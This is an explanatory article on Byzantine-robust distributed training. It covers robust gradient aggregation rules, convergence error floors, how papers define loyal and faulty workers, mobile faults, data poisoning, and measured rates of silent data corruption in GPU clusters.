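# Loyal and Byzantine workers in distributed learning, and faults that come and go

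## How training is shared among machines and what a faulty one can do

Byzantine-robust distributed learning studies how to train a model on many machines when some of them return wrong results, by accident or on purpose. Researchers call a machine loyal (or honest) if it does its task correctly, and Byzantine if what arrives from it can be anything. Some researchers apply these labels for a whole training run, others for one round of training or a single computation, and the guarantees they can prove depend on that choice.

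### Gradients, noise and rounds

A machine-learning model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which together form a vector $x$. Training searches for an $x$ that makes a loss function $f(x)$ small, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit the data. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is a vector containing the slope of the loss for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats that step many times.

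The exact gradient requires a pass through all the data, which is too slow when there are millions of examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random sample for each step instead. Robbins and Monro proposed the method, and Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, describe it as the core strategy for large problems. The sample yields a stochastic gradient $g$, which is right on average but off in any single draw. The gradient noise $\sigma$ measures how far off:

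$$\mathbb{E}[g]=\nabla f(x),\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|g-\nabla f(x)\|^2\le\sigma^2 .$$

A larger sample gives less noise, but slowly. A hundred examples in place of one cut $\sigma$ to a tenth.

In distributed training a server keeps the parameters and $n$ workers compute gradients. At the start of round $t$ the server sends the current parameters $x_t$ to all workers. Each worker draws its own sample, computes a stochastic gradient at $x_t$ and sends it back. The server then combines the $n$ messages $g_{t,1},\dots,g_{t,n}$ with an aggregation rule $A$ and takes a step of size $\eta$:

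$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,A(g_{t,1},\dots,g_{t,n}).$$

Training stops after $T$ rounds. In ordinary training $A$ is the mean. The mean of $n$ independent gradients has noise of only $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so adding machines makes the estimate more accurate. The theory assumes that the server is reliable. If a worker sends nothing, the server can fill in a default vector, such as zero.

### One bad message and the average

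*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication channels as reasons workers go wrong. It adds coordinated attacks where the workers are phones or computers that belong to other people.

Suppose ten workers are training a model with one parameter, and the true gradient is 1. Nine workers send estimates of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and the tenth sends −1000. The mean of the ten numbers is −99.1, while their median is 1.0. With a step size of 0.01, the parameter should fall by 0.01, but averaging makes it rise by 0.99, about a hundred times as far and in the wrong direction.

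Weighting the messages differently does not help. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single Byzantine worker can force any weighted sum of the messages, with fixed non-zero weights, to equal any vector it chooses. To make the mean equal $U$, the worker sends $nU$ minus the sum of the other messages. In the example above, a tenth message of −59 makes the mean −5. The worker must know what the others sent to do this, and theoretical work usually assumes that Byzantine workers do, to cover the worst case. The −1000 required no such knowledge, and a broken machine could have produced it.

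Throwing out absurd values removes the −1000, but Yin and colleagues point out that moderate values are hard to detect and can still do significant damage.

### Generals and traitors

The terms "loyal" and "Byzantine" in distributed learning come from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In the paper, divisions of the Byzantine army are camped around an enemy city, and their generals must agree on a plan while communicating only by messenger. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, but traitors may do anything. The story represents a computer system in which a broken component gives conflicting information to different parts of the system.

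Lamport and colleagues showed that, with ordinary messages, the generals can succeed only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal. This is because a traitor can tell one general "attack" and another "retreat", and the two cannot work out who misled them. A trusted server removes this difficulty, because every message goes to the same place and nobody else has to agree on what it was. Distributed learning can therefore work, in principle, if more than half of the workers are loyal. A majority is necessary because if half the messages read 0 and half read 1, the server has no grounds for preferring either.

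The 1982 paper suggests the remedy of combining the reports by a majority vote or a median. Machine learning researchers took up the idea in earnest in 2017. That year, Blanchard and colleagues published an aggregation rule called Krum, and Chen, Su and Xu's *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* introduced a version of gradient descent based on the geometric median.

### Robust aggregation rules

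A robust aggregation rule is a way of combining messages that a minority of bad ones cannot move far. Write $\delta$ for the Byzantine fraction, so that $\delta n$ of the $n$ workers are Byzantine. Four rules recur throughout the literature:

- The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and returns the median of the $n$ numbers received for it.
- The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It drops the $\delta n$ largest and the $\delta n$ smallest numbers and averages the rest. In the example it drops −1000 and 1.2 and returns 0.975.
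- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages, $\arg\min_v \sum_i \|v-g_i\|$. With squared distances the same formula would give the mean, as Chen and colleagues note, and the protection would be gone.
- Krum returns one of the messages. It scores each message by the sum of its squared distances to its nearest $n-\delta n-2$ neighbours and picks the message with the lowest score.

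The restriction to near neighbours in Krum looks fussy, but Blanchard and colleagues had a reason for it. Suppose the server simply picked the message with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two Byzantine workers can defeat that rule together. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the centre of all the messages away from the loyal ones, and the other sends a vector at the displaced centre, which then wins. Once distant messages drop out of the score, this no longer works. (Later papers often count $n-\delta n$ neighbours, including the message itself, which makes the theory slightly neater.)

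### What robustness guarantees

Each of these rules once came with its own definition of robustness, which made comparison awkward. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a common condition, and Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, state it in terms of the Byzantine fraction. A rule $A$ is $(\delta,\kappa)$-robust, for $\delta<1/2$, if for any vectors $g_1,\dots,g_n$ and any set $S$ of $(1-\delta)n$ workers,

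$$\|A(g_1,\dots,g_n)-\bar g_S\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|g_i-\bar g_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar g_S$ is the mean of the messages from $S$.

The squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the loyal messages is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the loyal messages. The condition has to hold for every possible $S$ because the server does not know which workers are loyal. When $S$ is the loyal set, the right-hand side contains no Byzantine message, so a Byzantine worker cannot raise the bound by sending larger numbers. The plain mean does not satisfy the condition for any finite $\kappa$.

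No rule can reduce $\kappa$ to zero while some workers are Byzantine. Suppose that of ten messages nine are 0 and one is 1. If the 1 came from the Byzantine worker, the loyal messages have zero variance, so the output has to be 0. If the 1 came from a loyal worker and one of the zeros from the Byzantine worker, the rule receives the same ten messages and still outputs 0. But the loyal average is now 1/9, so the squared error is 1/81 against a variance of 8/81. So $\kappa$ is at least 1/8 here, and Allouah and colleagues show by the same argument that it is at least $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ in general.

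They also worked out a value of $\kappa$ for each rule. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) have since tightened the value for Krum in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, and the table uses theirs.

| Rule | Proven value of κ | With δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $6\delta(1-\delta)/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.84 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $4(1-\delta)^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 5.1 |
| Geometric median | $4(1-\delta)^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 5.1 |
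| Krum | $5.83(1-\delta)/(1-2\delta)$ | 6.6 |
| Lower limit for any rule | $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ | 0.125 |

These are upper bounds, so a rule may do better than its entry, but the difference between the trimmed mean and the others is real. The trimmed mean's $\kappa$ shrinks as $\delta$ does, while Allouah and colleagues proved that $\kappa$ for the two medians and Krum stays at 1/3 or more whenever there is at least one Byzantine worker. Their remedy is to replace each message, before aggregation, with the average of its $n-\delta n$ nearest neighbours, which brings $\kappa$ down to the order of $\delta$ for these rules too. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring messages instead of returning just one. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that it is robust. With ten workers, one of them Byzantine, and an average over nine messages, their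 bound is about 2.6.

A $\kappa$ that does not vanish can do harm even when every worker is loyal. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of an odd number of loyal workers that each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true gradient is 0, but the median and Krum can only return +1 or −1. The same problem appeared in a more realistic test on handwritten digits, where half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. The medians and Krum kept choosing gradients from the two most common classes, and the model never learned the other eight.

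### Convergence and the error floor

Robustness concerns a single round, but the goal is a good model after many rounds. What "good" can mean depends on the shape of the loss.

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, with no local minimum above its lowest point, so a method converges if $f(x_T)$ approaches the lowest possible value as $T$ grows. If the loss also curves upward by at least some fixed amount $\mu$ everywhere, it is strongly convex. Plain gradient descent with exact gradients and no faults then converges quickly, shrinking the distance to the minimum by at least a fixed factor in every round.

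The losses of neural networks are not convex, and finding their lowest point is in general out of reach. The usual aim is therefore a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\le\varepsilon .$$

This is a weaker result, because the gradient is also zero at a saddle, where the loss decreases in some directions, and at a local minimum far from the lowest one. Convergence here means that $\varepsilon$ can be made arbitrarily small with enough rounds.

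With Byzantine workers, training may instead stop improving at an error floor, an error that remains however long it runs. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, analysed SGD with any robust rule of the kind defined above. If all loyal workers sample from the same data, the squared gradient, averaged over the run, is at most of the order

$$\frac{\sigma^2+\Delta}{\sqrt T}+\kappa\sigma^2,$$

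where $\Delta$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. A hundred times as many rounds cut the first term to a tenth and leave the second untouched. That second term is the floor. Ruan and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so a better proof would not make it go away. If the workers hold different data, their gradients disagree even without noise, and this disagreement adds a floor of its own.

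The floor comes from Byzantine messages that look normal. Late in training, the true gradient in the ten-worker example has fallen to 0.02. The nine loyal messages still scatter around it, now from −0.18 to 0.22. The Byzantine worker sends −0.18, the same value as one of the loyal workers. The trimmed mean of the ten messages is −0.005, which has the wrong sign, so the model takes a small step uphill. The messages in that round don't show which worker is Byzantine. According to Dorfman and colleagues, Byzantine workers can add a bias of order $\sigma\sqrt\delta$ per round in this way. Early in training the true gradient is much larger than this bias, but near a stationary point the bias can cancel the gradient that remains.

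Used on their own, all four rules give a memoryless method, meaning that each update depends only on the current round's messages. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no memoryless method avoids the floor on every problem. For any such method, given enough workers, there is a strongly convex problem on which the expected loss stays above the minimum by at least the order of $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, however many rounds it runs.

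## When a worker counts as loyal and when as Byzantine

The Byzantine fraction $\delta$ depends on how long a faulty worker counts as Byzantine. A machine that garbles one gradient in a thousand could count as Byzantine for that gradient alone or for all of training. Papers usually define this in a line or two of their setup, where it is easy to overlook.

### Judging by what arrives

One of the more explicit definitions comes from Yang and Li (2021), in *BASGD*. BASGD is a training method whose server does not wait for slow workers. The definition covers the workers that sent one or more gradients to the server in round $t$. Such a worker is loyal in that round if it finished all its tasks without any fault and the server correctly received every gradient it sent. Otherwise it is Byzantine. What the server receives from worker $i$ is therefore

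$$g_{t,i}=\begin{cases}\nabla f(x_{t'};z) & \text{if worker } i \text{ is loyal in round } t,\\ * & \text{if worker } i \text{ is Byzantine in round } t,\end{cases}$$

where $z$ is a training example that the worker drew from its own data and $*$ is any vector at all. The parameters $x_{t'}$ may be older than $x_t$, because other workers can move the model on while a slow one is still computing. Slowness alone does not make a worker Byzantine.

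Whether a worker counts as Byzantine depends on what arrives at the server, regardless of intent. If the network scrambles or drops a correct gradient, the worker is Byzantine for that round, just as if an attacker had taken it over. Yang and Li explicitly treat accidents and attacks alike, and give bit flips in a worker's memory or on the communication link as examples of accidents. Lamport and colleagues reasoned the same way. With ordinary messages, nobody can tell a broken line between two processors from a broken processor, so the number of traitors that an algorithm tolerates has to include both.

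The server can tell when a message is missing, but it may mistake a wrong vector for a right one. Chen and colleagues still call a machine Byzantine if it sends nothing. *AMECOS* (2024), a framework for specifying distributed systems, distinguishes a process with an omission fault, which loses messages but follows its algorithm, from a Byzantine process, which may deviate from the algorithm in any way.

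A Byzantine worker may send wrong vectors but does not have to, so the star can also stand for the correct gradient. In *Distributed Computability in Byzantine Asynchronous Systems* (2013), an adversary chooses the faulty processes, and they count as faulty whatever they then do. In a system where processes can only crash, however, the faulty ones are exactly those that halt. In *Money Transfer Made Simple* (2020), a process is faulty in a run only if it commits a failure in that run. Proofs rarely depend on which definition is used, because a guarantee that holds whatever the faulty processes do must also hold if they do nothing wrong.

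The star also doesn't specify what a Byzantine worker knows. Most theory assumes that it can see what the loyal workers send, and in Chen and colleagues' model it also knows the server's random choices. In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) assume that Byzantine workers can cooperate but cannot observe loyal workers' messages. The 2021 BASGD paper claimed resistance to malicious attacks in general, but the journal version, Yang and Li's *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2023), limits this claim to attackers that are not omniscient.

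### A run, a round or a gradient

The subscript $t$ in Yang and Li's definition means a worker can be loyal in one round and Byzantine in the next. Other papers apply the label to a longer or shorter stretch of work.

| The label lasts for | Used by | Loyal workers | When the set may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | Karimireddy and colleagues | $G$ | Never |
| One round | Chen and colleagues, Yang and Li | $G_t$ | Between rounds |
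| One gradient | Dorfman and colleagues | $G_t^k$ for the $k$-th gradient of round $t$ | Also within a round |

Karimireddy and colleagues assume that at least $(1-\delta)n$ workers follow the protocol from start to finish, while the rest may send anything. They need this assumption because without it their lower bound for memoryless methods would apply to every method. A Byzantine worker might try to get around it by posing as someone else, so they suggest that the server register all participants in advance.

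Chen and colleagues allow an attacker to take over a new set of up to $\delta n$ machines in each round. The attacker can make a machine send false messages to the server but cannot alter the data stored on it, so a machine that the attacker abandons sends a correct gradient in the next round. Their method also tolerates altered data, but on at most $\delta n$ different machines, counted over the whole training run rather than per round.

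Dorfman and colleagues also start with one label per worker per round. They then refine it because a worker in their method may compute several gradients in a round, and some of its training examples may be poisoned (tampered with by an attacker). Whether a gradient is good then depends on which example the worker drew. They call a round static if every worker keeps its label throughout, and dynamic otherwise.

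The relevant count of Byzantine workers is the number that fail within the stretch of work the server combines into one input. Suppose ten workers compute eight gradients each in a round, and a different worker returns a bad gradient at each of the eight steps. Only one worker in ten is Byzantine at any step, but eight of the ten are Byzantine for the round if a single bad gradient is enough to count. If the server averages each worker's eight gradients and then takes the median of the averages, eight of its ten inputs contain a bad gradient and the median offers no protection. If it takes a median at each step and then averages the eight medians, nine of the ten inputs to each median are good.

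### Once faulty, always faulty

In the older field of distributed computing, a process (a program running on one of the machines) usually counts as correct or faulty for the whole run. The textbook by Coulouris, Dollimore and Kindberg defines a correct process as one that "exhibits no failures at any point in the execution under consideration". Under this definition, a process that crashes in the last second counts as faulty for the whole run.

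Whether a process counts as correct can depend on whether it is judged over the whole execution or at a particular moment, as Kindberg (2003) acknowledges in *Correctness and the Consensus Problem*, a note on the book. Suppose ten processes have to agree on a value. Nine propose A, one proposes B, and everyone adopts whichever proposal arrives first. The sender of B crashes immediately after sending it, and B arrives first. The problem requires that if all correct processes propose the same value, they also choose that value. If the sender of B counts as faulty because it crashed during the execution, the correct processes all proposed A but chose B, which breaks the rule. If it counts as correct because it had not yet crashed when it proposed B, the correct processes did not all propose the same value, and the rule is not broken. Kindberg leaves the choice to the application.

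For distributed learning, the whole-run label has a convenient property: it already covers intermittent faults. A Byzantine worker may act correctly for as long as it likes, so a worker that fails only in rounds 17 and 4,002 is just a Byzantine worker that sends correct gradients the rest of the time. Write $B_t$ for the workers that are faulty in round $t$. A theorem about a fixed Byzantine set then applies to the set

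$$B=B_1\cup B_2\cup\dots\cup B_T$$

of all workers that ever fail, as long as $B$ contains fewer than half of the workers.

If faults depend on the gradients, counting only the workers that never fail as loyal can bias the loyal gradients. Suppose a worker's arithmetic overflows whenever its gradient is unusually large. The workers that never fail are then the ones that happened to draw smaller gradients, so their average is too small. A proof that assumes the loyal gradients are right on average no longer works.

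The bigger difficulty is that $B$ can only grow. If 100 workers each fail in 0.1% of rounds, independently of one another and of earlier rounds, the expected number that have failed at least once after $T$ rounds is $100\,(1-0.999^T)$.

| Rounds | Workers that have failed at least once | Workers faulty in an average round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 39 | 0.1 |
| 693 | 50 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 0.1 |
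| 5,000 | 99 | 0.1 |

After about 693 rounds, half the workers have failed at some point, and a theorem that labels each worker loyal or Byzantine for the whole run no longer applies. Yet nine rounds in ten have no faulty worker, and the chance that half the workers fail in the same round is about 1 in $10^{121}$. Adding machines does not help, because the expected share of workers that have ever failed depends only on the failure rate and the number of rounds. Halving the failure rate delays this point to about round 1,386.

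The guarantee weakens well before it stops applying. With a whole-run label and 500 rounds of training, a server using the trimmed mean should be set to drop 39 values at each end, which leaves only 22 of the 100 to average. The proven $\kappa$ is then about 29, compared with 0.06 for a single Byzantine worker in 100.

Training need not go wrong at round 693, because faults this rare would barely affect a median that the server recomputes each round. The whole-run count describes these faults very poorly.

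### Faults that move

Researchers in distributed computing developed mobile-fault models for the same problem. In these models an adversary controls $q$ agents that move from process to process, and a process is faulty while an agent occupies it. Only $q$ processes are faulty at any one time, but every process may become faulty at some point during a long run. Ostrovsky and Yung were thinking of computer viruses. *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2016) gives a non-malicious example, a magnetic field that disturbs different sensors at different times.

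This is close to Chen and colleagues' changing set, but the mobile-fault models also account for the damage a fault leaves behind. *Optimal Storage under Unsynchrononized Mobile Byzantine Faults* (2017) calls a process "cured" when it is no longer faulty and runs its program correctly again, but from an invalid state, so what it sends may still be wrong.

Bonomi and colleagues worked out what this costs in approximate agreement, a task in which processes exchange numbers until all their values lie close together. They built on a result by Kieckhafer and colleagues for a mixture of faults. Suppose $a$ processes may tell different receivers different things, $s$ processes send the same wrong value to everyone, and $b$ processes fail in a way that everyone can see, for example by staying silent. A standard family of averaging algorithms then needs

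$$n>3a+2s+b .$$

Agents currently occupy $q$ processes, which have the kind of fault that takes the most processes to tolerate, so $a$ is at least $q$. Up to $q$ more processes are cured, meaning their agent has left since the last round, and the total depends on how the cured processes behave.

| What a cured process does for one round | Processes needed |
|---|---|
| There are none, because the agents never move | More than $3q$ |
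| It knows that it was faulty and stays silent | More than $4q$ |
| It does not know, and sends everyone the same possibly wrong value | More than $5q$ |
| It sends out messages that the departing agent prepared | More than $6q$ |

When a single trusted server is the only receiver, each Byzantine worker adds 2 to the bound on $n$ instead of 3, so a fixed set of $q$ Byzantine workers requires $n>2q$, the familiar majority condition. If another $q$ workers are cured and know that they should stay silent, the requirement is $n>3q$. If they unknowingly send wrong vectors, it is $n>4q$, because the $2q$ bad messages must remain a minority.

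Whether a worker can be in this half-recovered state depends on the training method. In plain SGD, a worker keeps only its data between rounds, so it recovers at once if the data are intact. A worker that keeps a running average of its past gradients (worker momentum) does not recover at once because, as Dorfman and colleagues point out, its earlier misbehaviour can still influence its messages after it becomes honest.

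If workers are not labelled loyal or Byzantine for the whole run, guarantees also have to be reworded. Reliable broadcast, for example, requires all correct processes to end up with the same message from a given sender. If every process may be faulty at some point, there is no fixed group of correct processes to which this requirement can apply. Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil (2023), in *Reliable Broadcast despite Mobile Byzantine Faults*, therefore define "correct" separately for each moment and each period of time. They also define processes that are correct infinitely often, for some minimum period each time. Even with these definitions, they proved that such broadcast is impossible unless an outside source tells a process when it was faulty.

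### What the loyal workers are minimising

In training, the goal itself can also depend on which workers are loyal. It doesn't if all workers draw their data from the same source, because each loyal gradient is then an estimate of the same $\nabla f(x)$, whichever worker computes it. Karimireddy and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Dorfman and colleagues all assume a common data source.

In federated learning the workers may be phones or hospitals that keep their data to themselves, and each has its own loss $f_i$. Without faults one would minimise the average of all $n$ losses. As Xiang and colleagues note, this is impossible when some workers are Byzantine (a worker that lies from start to finish never reveals what its data were). They follow the usual practice and minimise the average over the set $G$ of loyal workers:

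$$f_G(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}f_i(x).$$

Suppose three workers have the losses $(x-1)^2$, $(x-2)^2$ and $(x-6)^2$. If all three are loyal, the best $x$ is 3. If only the first two are loyal, it is 1.5. If only the last two are loyal, it is 4, and if only the first and third are loyal, it is 3.5.

Even when the set never changes, the server cannot find the right answer here. A Byzantine worker can behave exactly like an honest worker with unusual data, so the server may receive the same three losses in all three cases. Its safest choice is 2.75, which is at most 1.25 from the right answer. Lower bounds for workers with different data rely on the same kind of ambiguity. Xiang and colleagues give a lower bound on the squared gradient that more rounds do not reduce. It is of the order of $\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$ times the disagreement that remains among the loyal workers' gradients when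 their average is zero.

Now suppose the set of loyal workers changes between rounds, and the model is at $x=3$. In a round where the first two workers are loyal, the gradient of their average loss is 3, and the model should move down towards 1.5. If the last two are loyal in the next round, the gradient is −2, and the model should move up towards 4. Training can then minimize only an average of these losses, which depends on how often each worker fails. If exactly one worker is faulty in every round and they take equal turns, the long-run average has its minimum at 3, the same as if no worker had ever failed. If instead the third worker is faulty in 80% of rounds and each of the others in 10%, the minimum moves to 1.95.

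For honest machines with occasional faults, the average over all workers is again a reasonable goal, and the average over currently loyal workers is arguably the wrong one. A hospital whose connection fails one day in ten still has patients whom the model should serve, and it sends usable gradients on the other nine days. The server still has to work out on which days the connection failed.

### Arbitrary messages and poisoned data

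Definitions also differ on whether bad data make a worker Byzantine. On a literal reading of Yang and Li's formula, a worker that correctly computes a gradient on mislabelled images is loyal, since those are the examples it holds. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) treats data poisoning as a form of Byzantine failure. Poisoned data can do no more harm than arbitrary messages, because a Byzantine worker could send the gradient that the poisoned data would have produced.

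Poisoned data may stay in a worker's dataset for the whole run but affect only some of the gradients it sends. If 1% of the worker's examples are bad and it draws one example at a time, one gradient in a hundred is bad. If it averages over random batches of 100, about 63% of its gradients include at least one bad example, though averaging dilutes the effect.

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026, first posted in 2025) compares data poisoning with Byzantine faults. In its poisoning model, an attacker picks the bad workers' data before training, and those workers then follow the algorithm. Its Byzantine workers can send anything and can react to what the loyal workers send. Earlier theoretical work had found the two about equally harmful to optimisation, meaning how far training can lower the loss on the loyal workers' own examples.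 The paper studies their effect on generalisation, the difference between the loss on those examples and the loss on new ones.

They approached it through stability. Replace one training example of one loyal worker, train again, and see how much the loss on any given example can change. A method that is very sensitive to single examples may generalise badly. For convex losses and a particular robust rule, faulty workers add to this sensitivity an amount that grows, up to constant factors, as

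$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}}\ \text{ for Byzantine workers},\qquad \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\ \text{ for poisoned ones}.$$

The first expression is a proven lower bound on the worst case for $\delta$ of at least one third. At $\delta=0.4$ the two expressions equal 1.41 and 0.67, and at $\delta=0.49$ they equal 4.95 and 0.96.

In the proof, the extra harm arises because Byzantine workers can make the outcome depend on a single training example. The server's rule averages the $n-\delta n$ messages that lie closest together, meaning the group with the smallest variance in its most variable direction. Half the loyal workers send +1 and the other half send −1, while the Byzantine workers send a value somewhat above +1. The Byzantine messages and some of the +1s form the tightest group, so the server ignores every −1 and the model drifts steadily in one direction. The Byzantine workers also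 watch the loyal messages, and if one training example is different, they switch to a value so large that the rule discards it. The loyal messages then almost cancel, and the model stays close to where it started.

Poisoned workers cannot do this because they cannot react once training has begun, and their messages are still gradients of the loss function, which in this problem never exceed 1 in size. There is no such gap for optimisation because it depends on the error in each step's direction, and in the worst case poisoned gradients distort that direction as much as arbitrary vectors do.

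The proof uses an artificial problem, but Boudou and colleagues cite several experiments in which Byzantine attacks hurt generalisation more than poisoning does. When they tested the construction numerically with 15 workers, the Byzantine attack led to a larger generalisation error than the worst possible poisoning for every number of bad workers from 1 to 7. When fewer than a third of the workers are bad, nobody has yet proved whether the gap is more than a constant factor.

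Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic technique that lets a worker show that its gradient follows from data it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. Boudou and colleagues suggest that such proofs could prevent Byzantine failures. The proofs would not stop poisoning, so the server would still need a robust rule. A gradient corrupted by an accidental bit flip should also fail the check, and the server could then treat the message as if it had never arrived.

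## Why a worker may fail in one round and not in the next

A worker may fail in one round and not in the next because its fault depends on something that changes during training, such as the numbers a chip has to multiply, the chip's temperature, the software version or the records in a batch. An attacker may also choose to behave correctly for a while. The evidence is stronger for defective chips, which companies have counted in their clusters, than for part-time attackers, which the theoretical papers present as a possibility to guard against. A machine that breaks down completely is a minor problem for the server, because it sends nothing and a simple health check finds it.

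### Chips that return wrong numbers

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong result without signalling an error. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook in which a program that decompressed files kept losing some of them. Engineers traced the losses to a single core, one of a processor's independent calculating units. For the whole-number part of $1.1^{53}$, the core returned 0 instead of 156. It also returned 0 for $1.1^{68}$, but it got $1.1^{52}$ and $1.1^{78}$ right. The same inputs gave the same errors every time, and the machine's logs showed no sign of trouble. Although its errors are repeatable, such a core would fail only now and then in training, because its inputs change from round to round.

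Physical conditions also affect whether a worker fails. In each tick of a chip's clock, electrical signals have to pass through a chain of transistors, and if a signal arrives late, the chip can record a wrong bit. According to Meta (2025), silent faults depend on voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age, as well as on the data.

A new workload can expose an existing defect. *Cores that don't count* (2021), a paper from Google, calls cores with such defects "mercurial". According to the paper's account, quoted in the blog post *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), they were discovered when a correct, harmless change to a low-level library made servers use some rare instructions more heavily, and a few machines began to return wrong answers. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar case across training runs, in which a faulty machine had caused only subtle symptoms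 in earlier runs because the intermediate values in those models were smaller.

A worker sometimes gives different results even on identical work. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same small training job 50 times on a graphics processing unit (GPU, the kind of chip that does most training computation) that they knew to be faulty. Only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to matrix multiplication. When they scaled the inputs up and down, they found that errors occurred only in certain numerical ranges.

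*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from a large cluster at ByteDance. Engineers started ten runs from the same saved copy of a model. The loss jumped in runs 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the jumps in the later runs came at different steps than those in the earlier ones. A bug in the code would normally cause the jump at the same step every time. The researchers also took each defective GPU and replayed on it the computations that had first raised suspicion. The worst GPU got them wrong every time, and the one that failed least often got them wrong about once in 100 million replays.

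A chip can also work correctly at first and develop a fault later. Of the confirmed cases at ByteDance, engineers caught only a quarter in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Once a GPU begins to make silent errors, its error rate usually rises. Zheng and colleagues report the vendor's explanation that repeated heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

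### How often it happens

Meta puts the rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, whereas radiation, the classic cause of random bit flips, used to cause about one per million. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites the figures that Meta and Google published for training Llama 3 and Gemini. Lei and colleagues have since added a count from ByteDance.

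| Training | Silent corruption | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, about 16,000 GPUs for 54 days | 6 interruptions | One every 9 days, or per 3.5 million GPU-hours |
| Gemini | An estimate, not a count | One every week or two |
| ByteDance, 35 million GPU-hours | 18 incidents | One per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or every 8 days on 10,000 GPUs |

The figures agree better than one might expect for measurements of different things. Meta's six cases are only those that stopped the run and that engineers traced to silent corruption. They make up 1.4% of the 419 unexpected interruptions that *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Krishnamoorthy and Zorian, 2025) gives for the same run. Lei and colleagues checked selected calculations during training, and most of the incidents they found had set off no alarm in the training software.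 Theirs is the best measurement so far. It could still be too low, although other tests found only one more case.

The 18 incidents came from 13 GPUs, and every fault that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same device. So the defect is permanent even though the failures are intermittent. This matters for the whole-run label because, if the failures come from a few defective chips, the set of workers that have ever failed stops growing once each of those chips has failed, instead of growing to include nearly every worker. Only chips that deteriorate later would add to it.

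The number of workers with a defective chip depends on how many chips make up each worker. Large models don't fit on one GPU, so a worker may be a group of GPUs that together hold one copy of the model. If one chip in a thousand is defective, a group of $m$ chips contains at least one defective chip with probability $1-0.999^m$, which is 0.8% for a group of 8 and 39% for a group of 500. With groups of 700, about half the workers would contain a defective chip, so labeling each worker loyal or Byzantine for the whole run would again be useless.

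Testing the chips beforehand misses many faulty ones, so a chip that passes may still fail on the real workload. Lei and colleagues say that standard diagnostic tools find about 70% of faulty GPUs, while Zheng and colleagues, also drawing on ByteDance's experience, say that synthetic tests miss more than 60%.

### How large the errors are

The same defect can be harmless in one round and disastrous in another, because the damage from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is and whether it was 0 or 1. Training programs commonly store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two) and seven for the digits. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, with the exponent bits numbered from 0, flipping bit $j$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by $2^{2^j}$, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides it by the same factor.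 In a gradient entry of 0.001, for example, flipping the last digit bit changes the value by less than 1%. Flipping exponent bit 5, which is 1, makes it practically zero. Flipping exponent bit 3, which is 0, turns it into 0.256, and flipping exponent bit 7, also 0, turns it into about $3\times10^{35}$.

Real faults can do more than flip a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU down to its logic gates and found that single-bit flips were a minority. Other results had several wrong bits, or became zero, infinity or NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result).

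Ma and colleagues measured how much faulty hardware distorts whole gradients. A cloud provider gave them 15 machines that had failed its tests, and they trained the same model on each one and on a healthy machine. The software was deterministic, so any difference between the two had to come from the fault. After every step they copied the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one to stop errors from accumulating. In the worst step on the worst machine, the error was 5.1% of the length of the true gradient. On the other 14 it never exceeded 3.7%, although individual numbers inside the computation were sometimes wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

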